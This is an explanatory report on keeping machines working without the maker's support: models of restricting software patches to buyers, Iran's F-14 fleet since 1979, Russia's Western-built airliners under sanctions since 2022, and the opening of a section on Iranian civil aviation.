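| | Patches for everyone | Patches for buyers only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in, pirates | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of a break-in, buyers | 10% | 15% |
| Users who pirate | 94% | 40% |

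Restricting patches turns many pirates into customers, but it makes every buyer 50% more likely to suffer a break-in, even with the patch. The example holds the price and the quality of the patch fixed, but in the full model the company chooses both.

August and Tunca (2008) studied the same choice in *Let the Pirates Patch?*, using a model that combines piracy with network security. They found that a company does best by denying patches to pirates when the security risk is high and enforcement is weak, or when many consumers are inclined to pirate. When few consumers are inclined to pirate, denying them patches pays only if enforcement is strong. If patching is cheap enough for users, the company earns most by letting everyone patch. August and Tunca also warned that a company can use restrictions instead of spending money on security, which can leave society considerably worse off.

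The two models give conflicting results about what is best for society. August and Tunca found that open patching can be best when enforcement is weak, and that restrictions can be best when it is strong. Rahman and colleagues found that restrictions improve welfare when enforcement is weak, because the threat of attack leads the company to serve its buyers better. Restrictions also may not reduce piracy. In a later model, *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution*, the company can respond to the wider gap in quality between legal and pirated copies by raising its price, which may leave more pirates than giving everyone the patch would.

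## How well did Iran keep its F-14 fighters flying after 1979?

A fighter aircraft needs spare parts and skilled repair to keep flying, so losing the maker's support should hurt its owner much sooner than it would hurt the user of a pirated program, which runs without maintenance. In the CIA memorandum *Iran* (May 1980), analysts predicted that few if any of the country's F-14s would be airworthy after that December.

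They were wrong, because Iran still had about ten working F-14s at the start of 2026. But it never had the whole fleet working, and estimates of how many aircraft were usable in 1984 differ by a factor of about three.

### What Iran kept and what left with the Americans

Iran ordered 80 F-14s from the American company Grumman in 1974 and had received 79 by the 1979 revolution. Grumman had designed the F-14, a large two-seat fighter, for the US Navy. Its radar and Phoenix missiles let a crew attack an aircraft from about 100 miles away. Only the United States and Iran ever flew it. The sale included ten years of spare parts and American training for the pilots, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026).

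Sources disagree about how many F-14 crew members Iran had and how well they were trained. *A Brief Overview of the F-14A Tomcat in Iranian Service* (Cooper and Bishop, 2007) counts more than 120 qualified pilots and 80 radar officers, who sat behind the pilot and worked the weapons. The CIA counted fewer than 100 pilots, only three of whom had finished the full combat course. It also found that no radar officer had got beyond the first stage of training, which covered firing one missile at one target.

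About 800 Grumman engineers working in Iran left around the time of the revolution. Engineers in the United States had maintained the F-14's most sensitive parts. *Clipped Wings* (Salisbury, 2023) reports that the aircraft needed 50 hours of maintenance for every hour it flew. At that rate, keeping one F-14 in the air around the clock would take 150 people, each working eight hours a day.

Iranian pilots and technicians left too. Tom Cooper, an aviation historian who interviewed former crew members for Air & Space's *Persian Cats*, reported that 27 F-14 pilots left the country in 1979, 15 of them still in training. A pilot who stayed told him that many technicians had gone with the Americans, and that the new regime jailed some of the rest and murdered several.

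Iran still had a large stock of spare parts, but it had great difficulty keeping track of them. Salisbury quotes an American official who said in 1989 that the Iranians were constantly finding warehouses full of parts for their American equipment. Iran had also lost the maker's corrections, failure data, design authority and technicians all at once.

### The CIA's figures for 1980 and 1984

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the war lasted eight years. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) gives figures for Iran's three types of American-built fighter at the start of the war and in July 1984. The percentages below are calculated from these figures.

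| Type | Usable, September 1980 | Availability | Usable, July 1984 | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 98 of 195 | 50% | 35 of 80 | 44% |
| F-5 | 105 of 175 | 60% | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| F-14 | 30 of 76 | 39% | 15 of 70 | 21% |
| All | 233 of 446 | 52% | 70 of 230 | 30% |

The number of usable fighters fell by 163, mostly because Iran owned fewer aircraft. If each type had kept its 1980 availability, Iran would have had about 116 usable fighters in 1984 instead of 70. Lower availability therefore accounts for about 46 of the 163, and the shrinking of the fleet, mostly through combat, accounts for the other 117. The F-14 is the exception, because Iran had lost only six of them in the war. Nearly all of the fall from 30 to 15 usable F-14s was therefore in aircraft that Iran still owned but could not use.

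The CIA thought its figures for F-4s and F-5s were probably accurate to within ten aircraft. On that basis, Iran had 25 to 45 usable F-4s in 1984, or 31 to 56 per cent of its F-4 fleet, so the F-4's availability may not have fallen. The range for the F-5 is 13 to 38 per cent, well below its starting availability. The agency gave no margin for the F-14, but its text estimates 10 to 15 usable aircraft, and the table uses 15.

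The 1980 figures are weaker, because nobody had counted the usable aircraft. The CIA assumed that 50 per cent of F-4s, 60 per cent of F-5s and 40 per cent of F-14s had been ready, and multiplied those rates by the size of each fleet. Four months before the war, its analysts had written that they had too little evidence for a valid judgement on the number of working F-14s. According to Cooper's account in Air & Space, most of the F-14 fleet was out of action or lacked working radar in September 1980, but a dozen or so were back in service within days of the first clashes. If those dozen were all that Iran could use, the figure of 10 to 15 for 1984 shows no decline after four years of war and embargo.

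The F-5's record also suggests that the parts embargo was not the only cause of falling availability. The F-5's availability fell the most, even though Iran had flown it longer than any other fighter and knew it best, and the CIA had rated its parts problems as less severe than the F-4's. Heavy use and combat damage are possible reasons.

### Transport aircraft, whose parts were easier to buy

Iran's transport aircraft give a rough test of how much access to parts mattered. Some, such as the Boeing 707 and 747, were models also used as airliners, and Iran could buy parts for them by re-registering them as civilian.

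The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), based on overhead images of Iranian airfields up to the end of 1983, judged all 12 of the air force's 747s and eight of its nine 707s to be operational. It identified no grounded aircraft among 12 Fokker F.27s and 14 Falcon 20s, which are also civilian types. Iran's P-3 naval patrol aircraft did far worse. One or two of the six that the United States had delivered were usable.

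About nine in ten of the transports in the images were usable, compared with three in ten fighters in the 1984 table. This comparison overstates the difference, because the images leave out aircraft that Iran no longer had. Of the 60 C-130 military freighters Iran had before the war, 38 were still operational in 1984. Transports are also simpler than fighters, and Iraqi pilots shot at them less. Comparing the 747 with the P-3 is fairer, since both are large aircraft that do not dogfight. The difference between them suggests that parts mattered, although the comparison includes only six P-3s.

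### How many F-14s could fly?

The estimates for the war years are far apart.

| Period | Usable F-14s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1983 | 14–20 | CIA, counting aircraft "capable of flight" |
| July 1984 | 10–15 | CIA, counting "fully operational" aircraft |
| 1984 | 40 | Cooper in Air & Space |
| 1986 | 25 | Cooper in Air & Space |
| Whole war | 20–30 | Farzin Nadimi, a Washington analyst, in Michigan Public |

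Some of the gap comes from differing definitions of a usable aircraft, since one that can take off may have a broken radar. The CIA's method could also miss usable aircraft, because its analysts assumed that fighters in covered shelters were out of use if they saw no activity around them. In late 1983 the analysts noticed a slight rise in usable aircraft when they had expected a fall. They could not explain it, but guessed that Iran had become better at cannibalising aircraft for parts or was flying more aircraft with broken subsystems.

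Cooper relied on the memories of crews, who had good reason to speak well of their service. He says that on average about 40 per cent of the F-14s were ready for combat, which would be 28 aircraft out of 70. That falls within Nadimi's range and is probably the best single guess for the whole war.

### What the US Navy managed with full support

Even the US Navy could not use all its F-14s. Only 53 per cent of them were mission capable in fiscal 1979, meaning they could perform at least one of their assigned missions. Senator Sam Nunn cited this figure at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *Impact of Technology on Military Manpower Requirements, Readiness, and Operations* (1980). The true figure may have been lower, because the Navy's reports probably overstated readiness, according to *Readiness of Navy Tactical Air Forces* (1983) by the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

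The Navy's later figures are a little better. Its rate for the F-14A, the model Iran flew, ranged from 58 to 68 per cent between 1993 and 2000, according to GAO's *Navy Inventory* (2001). The Navy met its 65 per cent goal in only two of those eight years. In a typical year about a tenth of its F-14As were out of action for lack of parts, and its mechanics cannibalised aircraft, as Iran's did. In June 2000 its units had 229 outstanding orders for F-14 parts and had been waiting an average of 185 days for them.

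The CIA counted 55 of Iran's 70 F-14s as grounded in 1984. If Iran had matched the Navy's rate of 53 per cent usable, 33 would still have been grounded. The lost support, the war and Iran's own troubles together therefore account for about 22 of the grounded aircraft.

The Navy's record also makes Cooper's figure for 1984 hard to accept as it stands. Forty usable aircraft out of 70 is 57 per cent, slightly better than the Navy had managed with Grumman's help and an unrestricted supply of parts. The figure is more believable if it includes aircraft that could fly but weren't fit for combat.

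### Parts or people?

The CIA described F-14 parts as almost impossible to obtain, because they came only from the United States. Iran still got some, including parts that a smuggling ring stole from US Navy stores. But by 1984, crews had nearly used up the parts they could strip from grounded fighters, and Iran's aircraft industry was having little success making engine parts even for the older F-4.

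In Air & Space, Cooper blames the fall in usable F-14s on intensive flying and a lack of qualified maintainers, and calls the shortage of parts a common misconception. Nadimi told Michigan Public that Iran had large stockpiles but used them up very quickly.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The CIA's 1980 memorandum blamed the air force's decline on missing parts, but also on a purge of pilots, a drastic cut in training and poor maintenance. A shortage of skilled people can also look like a shortage of parts, because mechanics can't install a pump if no one knows which warehouse it is in.

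Iran could hire some replacements. In 1984 about 120 foreign technicians did or supervised much of the air force's difficult maintenance, many of them from countries such as South Korea that flew the F-4 and F-5. Even so, a major overhaul of an F-4 took four to six months, twice as long as before the war. No third country flew the F-14, so Iran could not hire technicians with experience of it from outside the United States.

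If Cooper is right that people were the main constraint, the loss of the maker's support may still explain much of the problem, because makers also supply technicians and training. But Iran also drove away or alienated people it already had. The CIA estimated that the new government purged more than a third of its 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war, and that at least another third died in the war's first two years. The government often replaced casualties with people it considered religiously fit, regardless of their professional skill. It apparently interfered less with flying at Shiraz, one of the two F-14 bases, perhaps because a mistake there would have left cities undefended.

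Ground crews sabotaged some aircraft, causing an F-5 to crash in 1982 and several F-14s to make emergency landings. The CIA attributed much of the sabotage to a rivalry between technicians and pilots that began before the revolution. Some pilots trusted their aircraft so little that they asked doctors to excuse them from flying.

Even full support from Grumman and the United States would not have prevented the purge, the war or the mechanics' anger. But the revolution brought both the purge and the embargo within about a year, so the F-14's record cannot show how much harm each did on its own.

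### The Phoenix missile

Iran's stock of Phoenix missiles declined even as its F-14s kept flying. Iran had received 284 of the missiles by late 1978, including ten for training. An Iranian captain told Air & Space that technicians from Hughes, the missile's maker, sabotaged 16 at the main F-14 base near Isfahan before leaving. He said the rest were safe in sealed cases in underground bunkers, although news reports at the time suggested that the whole stock was useless. He also said Iran later repaired the 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy.

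Crews fired few Phoenix missiles at the start of the war and more in 1981 and 1982. The CIA believed that by 1984 few of the 100 remaining missiles worked. It blamed bad storage, poor maintenance and a lack of parts. The missile could not operate without a special coolant, which Iran was short of, and Iranian technicians could not repair faults in its firing and guidance equipment.

Iran next ran out of batteries for its Phoenix missiles. Each missile carries a thermal battery, which sits inert for years, produces a burst of power when the crew fires the missile, and cannot be recharged. Cooper wrote that a lack of these batteries ended Iran's use of the Phoenix in 1986. Yet Cooper and Bishop credit a Phoenix with destroying an Iraqi Mirage fighter from almost 150 kilometres away in February 1987. Iran may have found more batteries or held a few good missiles back. Nadimi's simpler explanation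 is that Iran fired almost all of its Phoenixes. Iran could have used up the missiles that worked while others failed in storage.

Weak training limited the missile too. One F-14 pilot told Air & Space that the force had great pilots but very few good radar officers, which fits what the CIA had found in 1980.

Counts of usable aircraft don't show this kind of decline, because an F-14 without Phoenix missiles still counted as operational if it could fly. It had lost the weapon that made it special, but it still had its gun and shorter-range missiles, and it could find targets for other fighters if its radar worked. Iranian engineers adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched missile, for use on aircraft, and Iran later built copies of the Phoenix.

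### Combat results and accidents

Iran claims its F-14s destroyed at least 160 Iraqi aircraft during the war, 55 of them confirmed, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* (2026). Cooper and Bishop count more than 50 in the first six months. Nobody can establish the true total, because people tampered with the air force's records for political, religious and personal reasons.

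The losses are a little clearer. Iran acknowledges losing 16 F-14s, seven of them in accidents, which leaves nine lost in combat. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* lists eight combat losses, including one F-14 that an Iranian F-4 shot down by mistake.

The CIA concluded in 1984 that the Iranian air force had never been a significant factor in the war. But F-14 crews say their main job was to scare off Iraqi pilots, which a count of kills does not measure. One or two F-14s could make a whole formation turn back or drop its bombs early. Tankers refuelled the fighters on patrols of four to six hours, so a small number could cover a lot of sky. The tankers were Boeing 707s and 747s, airliner models for which Iran could still get parts. Outsiders also underestimated the fleet. In February 1986, shortly after F-14s shot him down, a captured Iraqi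 pilot told his interrogator that Iran had no working F-14s left.

Iran lost seven of its 79 F-14s, or 9 per cent, in wartime accidents. The US Navy had lost 8.87 F-14s per 100,000 flying hours since 1973, according to its undersecretary's figures in San Diego Reader's *The F-14*. By January 1989, crashes had destroyed 102 of the 576 built since 1971, or 18 per cent. Iran's percentage is lower, but it covers fewer years and probably far less flying.

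Comparing Iran's accident rate with the Navy's requires Iran's flying hours, which are unknown. At the Navy's rate, seven losses would take about 79,000 flying hours. For 25 usable aircraft over eight years, that is nearly 400 hours each per year, or more than an hour every day. If Iran's F-14s flew less than that, as seems likely, they crashed more often per hour than the Navy's did. The evidence is weak either way, because chance alone could easily have produced four accidents or ten instead of seven.

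### The fleet's last years

After the war, various claims put Iran's flyable F-14s at two to three dozen, but few could perform all of the aircraft's intended functions. Humid air from the Persian Gulf corroded them, and money was short. The US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, which left Iran as the only operator. When a large user retires a machine, the remaining users can often take spare parts from the scrapped ones for years, but the Pentagon shredded its retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

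In June 2025 Israel released videos of air strikes destroying five Iranian F-14s. Cooper estimated that about ten, or 13 per cent of those Iran had received, were still operational when the next war began in February 2026.

In early March the Israeli air force said it had struck buildings housing F-14s at Isfahan, according to NDTV's *Tomcats Down*. Satellite images in TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026) show F-14s outside the hangars on February 22 and missing on March 9, with a scorch mark where one had been. Analysts counted at least eight destroyed aircraft at the base, and The Space Review concluded that the last of the fleet was gone.

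Cooper doubts it. He told Michigan Public that some of the targets in Israel's footage were wooden decoys, which had stood in the same places for years. In 1983, CIA analysts had already seen stripped Iranian fighters parked near runways, probably to pass as working ones.

The evidence since then conflicts on whether Iran has any F-14s left. In late April a US Senate committee approved a bill that would let a museum restore one retired American F-14 to flying condition. *US 'Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet* (Jennings, 2026) took this as a sign that Iran had none left, presumably because Washington no longer seemed worried about parts reaching Iran. But MiGFlug's *Iran's F-14 Tomcats Turn 50* (2026), a post on a commercial aviation blog, describes footage from June 10 of Iranian F-14s landing after combat missions. If the footage is genuine and recent, at least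 two survived the strikes.

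## What has happened to Russia's Western-built airliners since 2022?

All 12 of the Iranian air force's 747s were usable at the end of 1983, probably because airlines around the world used the same parts. Russian airlines have tested the advantage of widely used parts on a much larger scale since 2022. They lost the support of Airbus and Boeing that year but kept several hundred of the two companies' jets.

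Most of Russia's Western-built airliners still fly. About a fifth of the aircraft at Russia's largest airlines were idle in summer 2026, roughly twice the normal share. Reported malfunctions have risen, though nobody can say reliably by how much. No Western-built airliner flown by a Russian airline appears to have had a fatal accident since 2022.

### What the airlines lost

Russia's passenger fleet had 1,287 aircraft in April 2022, according to *Flying blind* (2023), an investigation by the exiled Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. Of these, 817 were foreign-made, and they carried 95 per cent of the country's air passengers. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the European Union banned the supply of civil aircraft, parts, maintenance and insurance to Russia. Airbus and Boeing suspended parts and services.

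Foreign leasing companies owned many of the jets and demanded them back. The Russian government let the airlines keep them, and by April the airlines had moved most of them onto the Russian register. Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) reports 515 leased aircraft before the dispute and 407 after other countries seized some and the airlines returned or bought others. By 2025 the airlines had settled the owners' claims on 204 of the 407, but the settlements did not restore the makers' support.

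Pilots also lost their charts. Airlines had used American or German navigation databases, which the suppliers update every 28 days. The Insider's *We were flying with paper maps* quotes Russian airline staff under changed names. In it, a Boeing 737 pilot said the data kept coming for about a month after the makers left. Crews then carried a large suitcase of paper charts until Russian apps appeared six months to a year later. A former pilot said the first charts from Aeroflot's new supplier had errors that could have put an aircraft in the wrong place.

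The airlines had also relied on workshops in Turkey and Europe for heavy maintenance, in which mechanics take much of an aircraft apart to inspect it. The most demanding of these checks is due once every 12 years, so an airline can go for some time before losing access to these workshops affects it.

### The grounding that never came

In 2022, Russia's Western-built fleet was expected to be grounded within months, according to *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*, a report by the Ukrainian monitoring group BlackSeaNews. Four years later, the fleet was still carrying many passengers. The state-controlled Aeroflot group has about half the aircraft at Russia's largest airlines. It carried 26 million people in the first half of 2026, 0.3 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Interfax's *Aeroflot Group's passenger traffic down 4.3% amid flight restrictions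 in June* (2026).

The main reason is that the airlines kept getting parts. Salisbury's *Wings Still Clipped?* (2025) extends his earlier work on embargoed air forces to Russia. Before the war, S7, the largest private airline, got about 90 per cent of its spare parts from the United States and Europe. That share fell to 3 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates came to supply 30 per cent, Turkey 20 per cent and China 10 per cent. At one point 20 per cent came from the Maldives, a country of about 500,000 people.

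Small traders in such places buy Western parts and send them on. When the United States and Europe put pressure on the Gulf and Turkish routes, traders shifted to India. BlackSeaNews reports that from 2023 on, one Indian firm received at least 80 shipments from Boeing, most of which ended up with Russian buyers. It estimates that about two-thirds of the parts reaching Russia were new and came directly from the original manufacturers. If so, Western makers were still unintentionally supplying a large part of the fleet's needs.

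Russian airlines pay well above the market price for parts. Salisbury describes the trade in an 11-kilogram navigation unit that couriers carried to Russia in suitcases on passenger flights. Buyers usually paid 1.7 to 2.4 times the market price, and in one case at least 8.5 times. An Aeroflot engineer told The Insider that the airline pays two to three times the real cost of brakes and cannot verify their quality.

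Estimates of the whole trade are far apart:

| Source | Period | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSeaNews | February 2022 to September 2024 | Airbus and Boeing parts | About €1 billion |
| Salisbury | 2023 | Civil aviation parts | $2 billion |
| The Insider | 2024 | Foreign engines and components | $43 million |

The Insider's figure for 2021 was $152 million, so on its count imports fell by about 70 per cent. Traders declare some parts under vague headings such as "machinery parts", which a search of customs records for aircraft parts would miss. That could explain a low total, but not why Salisbury's figure for one year is about twice the BlackSeaNews figure for more than two and a half years. Because prices are higher, the value of imports also overstates how many parts arrived.

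### Repairs, stripped aircraft and looser rules

Russian companies opened large maintenance centres in Arkhangelsk, Moscow and St Petersburg. The 737 pilot said the centres could do any work except engine repair. He also passed on a rumour that specialists from Western airlines visit unofficially to explain what to do. Aeroflot sent an Airbus to Iran for maintenance in 2023, but five months later the work was unfinished and due to end the following March.

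The government legalised stripping airliners for parts in 2023. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that 25 to 30 per cent of the fleet had probably been involved, but warned that no precise data existed. The engineer thought that predictions of mass cannibalisation had not really come true, because airlines could buy parts on the grey market.

Some stripped aircraft fly again. The 737 pilot described one that stood without an engine in 2023 while mechanics took parts from it. The airline later bought new components, rebuilt the aircraft and put it back into service. Rarer types are harder to restore. Aeroflot has five Airbus A350s, and by 2025 it had partly dismantled one to keep the other four flying.

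Airlines have also kept aircraft in service by accepting faults that would once have grounded them. Every airliner type has a minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be broken at takeoff and under what conditions. A crew may fly with a broken weather radar, for example, if the route is clear of storms. According to the engineer, Aeroflot rewrote its internal rules so that many faults no longer ground an aircraft. An aircraft could once fly for only ten days with an expired database, but Aeroflot's databases had officially been out of date for three years.

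When brakes ran short, Aeroflot told pilots to use them sparingly and to leave the runway at its far end. This reduces brake wear but leaves less room to stop if the runway is slippery. Salisbury reports that Russian airlines made 2,000 flights in 2022 on aircraft with expired parts. Such practices keep more aircraft available to fly but may also raise the failure rate.

Some airlines are extending the service lives of whole aircraft. *Russia's Ural Airlines to Extend Airbus A320 Lifespan Amid Parts Shortages* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Ural Airlines plans to do this with its A320s, reportedly raising the limit beyond 96,000 flight hours. An aircraft that flies ten hours a day takes about 26 years to reach that total. Without Airbus's test results or its reports from other operators, Russian engineers now have to decide how often to check these old airframes for cracks.

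### Engines that Russia cannot overhaul

Engines have been harder to maintain than most parts. Mechanics can fit a smuggled brake or navigation unit, but overhauling a jet engine takes a specialised workshop with the right tools, data and test equipment. Salisbury cites reports from 2024 that one Russian company had learned to overhaul A320 and 737 engines, presumably the older types.

The newer A320neo's engines burn 10 to 15 per cent less fuel, but the engineer said that Aeroflot cannot repair them. Aeroflot makes the remaining engine life last longer by saving these aircraft for routes too long for its older A320s. Airlines that own many newer jets are less able to do this. S7 had 33 of its 104 aircraft out of service in summer 2026, mostly because of engine problems.

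Some of those 33 might have been idle even with full support. The 737 pilot called the new engines "extremely temperamental". An airline with the maker's help would also have had to take them off for repair, but it could have sent them to a workshop and got them back.

### How many aircraft are flying?

The best public figures on availability come from Kommersant, a Russian business daily. In June 2026 it used flight-tracking data and other sources to count idle aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines, which carry more than 90 per cent of passengers. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) gives the totals. Experts consider it normal for about 10 per cent of aircraft to be idle, and the last column subtracts that share from each count.

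| Airlines | Aircraft | Idle | Share idle | Idle beyond a normal 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot group | 349 | 37 | 11% | About 2 |
| S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% | About 23 |
| The other seven | 218 | 60 | 28% | About 38 |
| All 11 | 673 | 130 | 19% | About 63 |

(The published figures for the groups add up to 671 aircraft, two short of the total.)

Almost all the abnormal idleness is at airlines outside the Aeroflot group, although every airline in the table is under the same sanctions. Pobeda, the group's low-cost airline, had all 42 of its Boeing 737s in service. The type of aircraft seems to explain part of the gap. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) noted that airlines with more of the newer Western jets had struggled most to get engines, parts and maintenance. Aeroflot probably also has more money, more political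 help and a larger fleet to take parts from. If it has loosened its rules as much as its staff claim, a stricter airline would ground some of the aircraft that Aeroflot still flies.

Flight-tracking data show that an aircraft is not flying, but not why. But an airline is unlikely to leave an airworthy jet parked in summer, the busy season, and Kommersant found that prolonged maintenance was the main reason aircraft were idle.

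Rosaviatsiya, the civil aviation agency, gives a more favourable figure. In late 2025 it counted 1,135 aircraft at commercial airlines and classed 1,088 of them, or 96 per cent, as airworthy, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). Its count covers more airlines than Kommersant's. The two counts also measure different things, since an aircraft can be legally airworthy and still be waiting for an engine.

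Russia's aviation watchdog has given a less reassuring account. Its head, Vladimir Kovalsky, said in February 2026 that it had suspended more than 480 aircraft, about half the fleet, over breaches between 2023 and 2025. Because this total covers three years, the number out of use on any one day would have been much lower. His inspectors also found falsified maintenance records and repairs by unauthorised organisations.

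### Have malfunctions quadrupled?

Russia has no public register of minor incidents, so in 2023 Novaya Gazeta Europe collected reports from news outlets, an aviation website and the Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates accidents in Russia and several neighbouring countries. The newspaper found more than 120 incidents on passenger aircraft in the first eight months of 2023. The average for the same months of 2018 to 2022 was 55, even though airlines flew more in most of those years.

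Journalists may simply have become keener to report breakdowns. But the newspaper also found that foreign-made aircraft accounted for about 60 per cent of the 2023 incidents, having never exceeded 40 per cent before. Applying those shares to the totals gives a rough comparison:

| Aircraft | January–August average, 2018–2022 | January–August 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made | At most 22 | About 72 | At least 3.3 times |
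| Russian- or Soviet-made | At least 33 | About 48 | At most 1.5 times |
| All | 55 | About 120 | 2.2 times |

Better reporting should have raised the incident counts for both groups by a similar factor, unless journalists took a special interest in Boeings and Airbuses. Incidents rose much more among foreign-made aircraft, which suggests that losing the makers' support was part of the cause. Even so, Russian- and Soviet-made aircraft had about 40 per cent of the incidents while carrying only around 5 per cent of the traffic.

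The newspaper counted 208 incidents by the end of November 2024, up from 161 in 2023. The count included only aircraft that were officially ready for flight with passengers on board, according to 112.ua's *The number of incidents involving Russian aircraft reached a record in 2024* (2024). The incident rate rose most for the Superjet 100, a Russian-built jet, so problems with Western airliners do not explain the whole increase.

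The newspaper reported more than 800 malfunctions that led to a cancelled flight or an emergency landing between January and late November 2025. It took that figure from Aviaincident, a channel that collects reports of aviation incidents. It compared this with just over 200 a year earlier, which looks like the 208 from the narrower count. If so, some of the fourfold rise comes from counting more kinds of event and using a source that includes more of them.

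A channel like Aviaincident can show which faults are happening and to whom. It cannot give a failure rate, because Rosaviatsiya has kept traffic statistics secret since 2022. It also cannot show how many similar faults went unnoticed in earlier years.

JACDEC, a German company that tracks airline safety worldwide, recorded a clear increase in incidents in Russia since 2022, but no such jump. Its data in The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* show an average of 66 incidents a year since 2022, and just over 60 in 2025 by October. JACDEC's chief executive, Jan-Arwed Richter, attributed some of the increase to a lack of certified parts, such as brakes and turbine components, and some to more open public sources.

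However, under-reporting makes problems look rarer than they are. Current and former Aeroflot employees told the investigative outlet Proekt that the airline had asked staff not to record defects, so that the rules would not force it to ground aircraft (The Moscow Times, *Russian Airlines Ask Employees to Report Fewer Aircraft Malfunctions*, 2024). Such a policy would hide worn parts more easily than emergency landings.

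Together, the counts make it likely that malfunctions had at least doubled by 2024 compared with the years before the invasion. The further fourfold rise in 2025 is doubtful.

The charter airline Azur Air had some of these incidents. On January 23, 2026, one of its Boeing 757s had an engine failure on its way from Thailand and made an emergency landing in China. Five days later the same aircraft had another problem on a flight from Vietnam, according to www1.ru's *Boeing breaks down one after another* (2026). FlightGlobal (2026) reported that the regulator, Rosaviatsiya, restricted the airline for three months after an inspection found violations, though Azur Air blamed a series of unrelated events. By early June Rosaviatsiya had barred three of the airline's nine aircraft after inspectors used a borescope, a camera on a thin tube, and found engine problems, according to Charter 97's *Russia's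 Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out Of* (2026).

### Accidents

Official figures show no increase in accidents to match the malfunctions. The Interstate Aviation Committee's *IAC has prepared a Report on State of Aviation Safety for 2025* records 31 accidents for the committee's member states in 2025, down from 46 in 2024. Fatal accidents fell from 19 to 14, the fewest in 20 years. Russia had 27 of the 2025 accidents, including 12 fatal ones that killed 73 people, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

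These totals cover all civil aviation, including helicopters and light aircraft, so they are a poor guide to the safety of Airbuses and Boeings. The crash of a Soviet-built An-24 in July 2025 caused 48 of the 73 deaths. The committee linked about 75 per cent of the events in 2024 to human factors (*IAC has prepared a Report on State of Aviation Safety for 2024*).

JACDEC's records, which concentrate on larger aircraft, show a similar pattern. The number of aircraft destroyed has stayed fairly steady. Deaths have averaged about 30 a year over the past decade, compared with 71 a year between 2000 and 2010. Richter did not think the shortage of parts had reached the point "where aircraft actually crash".

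Public sources show no fatal accidents involving Western-built airliners in Russian service since the invasion. Salisbury knew of no major accidents by September 2025, which is true only if the An-24 is excluded. The Interstate Aviation Committee's notices from January to mid-May 2026 concern light aircraft, helicopters and an An-2 biplane (Interstate Aviation Committee, 2026). Industry insiders told Roslyakov in August that Russia had so far avoided a safety crisis (*Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*, 2026).

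Fatal accidents are rare everywhere, which limits what this record can prove. IATA (2026), the international airline association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025. At that rate, a fleet making a million flights a year would average nearly five years between fatal accidents.

Russian pilots also face dangers that Airbus and Boeing could not remove. Pilots told The Insider that false GPS signals, a by-product of the war, set off so many false warnings that crews switch off the systems that alert them to nearby ground or aircraft. Russian air defences brought down an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny, although its owner was not under sanctions. A cyberattack in July 2025 erased Aeroflot's records of where its parts came from and how much life they had left. The Aeroflot engineer considered flying with the airline much less safe after the attack.

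### A shrinking fleet

The airlines have few ways to replace worn-out aircraft. By Salisbury's count, they had added only 11 to a fleet of 865 since the war began. They have also taken old Russian- and Soviet-designed aircraft out of storage. Ten of a planned 12 had reached airlines by early 2026, according to Bodnar's *Russian airlines to return mothballed aircraft to the skies in 2026*.

Rosaviatsiya's head, Dmitry Yadrov, warned in October 2025 that Russia could lose 339 aircraft within five years in the worst case, 109 of them foreign-made. BlackSeaNews attributes to Russian officials a gloomier forecast that about 200 Western aircraft, or 30 per cent, would retire over a similar period. Either decline would be much slower than the collapse within months that people expected in 2022.

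By autumn 2026 Russia was looking abroad for complete aircraft. In October it asked Vietnam for a wet lease, in which the owner supplies the aircraft, crew and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as illegally re-registered Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Tescan's *Rusia a cerut unei mici țări asiatice să-i închirieze avioane* (2026) reports that Ethiopia had already refused. A wet lease would get around the loss of support, since the aircraft would come with people who could still ask Airbus or Boeing for help. But owners hesitate because the jets would be Western-built, and the United States and Europe could punish a Vietnamese airline for supplying them. Since February 2025 the European Union has barred airlines that provide aircraft or crews to Russia from flying to Europe.

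The government is meanwhile preparing to rely on the jets it has. The rules that let airlines keep the leased aircraft expire at the end of 2026, and in November the transport ministry proposed extending them until the end of 2028.

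## What does Iran's civil aviation record show after decades of sanctions?

Russian airlines have managed without Airbus and Boeing for four years. Iranian airlines have been under American sanctions for decades, with one short break, so their record is a better guide to what happens as aircraft get old. Shortly before the 2026 war, 40 to 50 per cent of Iran's passenger aircraft were out of use. A rough estimate puts the country's rate of fatal accidents between 2009 and 2018 far above the world average. But officials have mostly blamed individual crashes on crews and weather. In one crash, investigators linked a missing safety system to the sanctions but did not consider it the main cause.

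### What the sanctions blocked

American rules forbid unlicensed exports to Iran, including exports of most foreign aircraft. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, a seller needs an American licence if more than 10 per cent of an aircraft's content is American and under export control. *OFAC Suspends General License J-1 and Grounds Iran's Aviation Sector* (Epstein, Connor and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost every airliner reaches that level because of its engines and electronics. So an Iranian airline could not escape the sanctions by choosing Airbus over Boeing.

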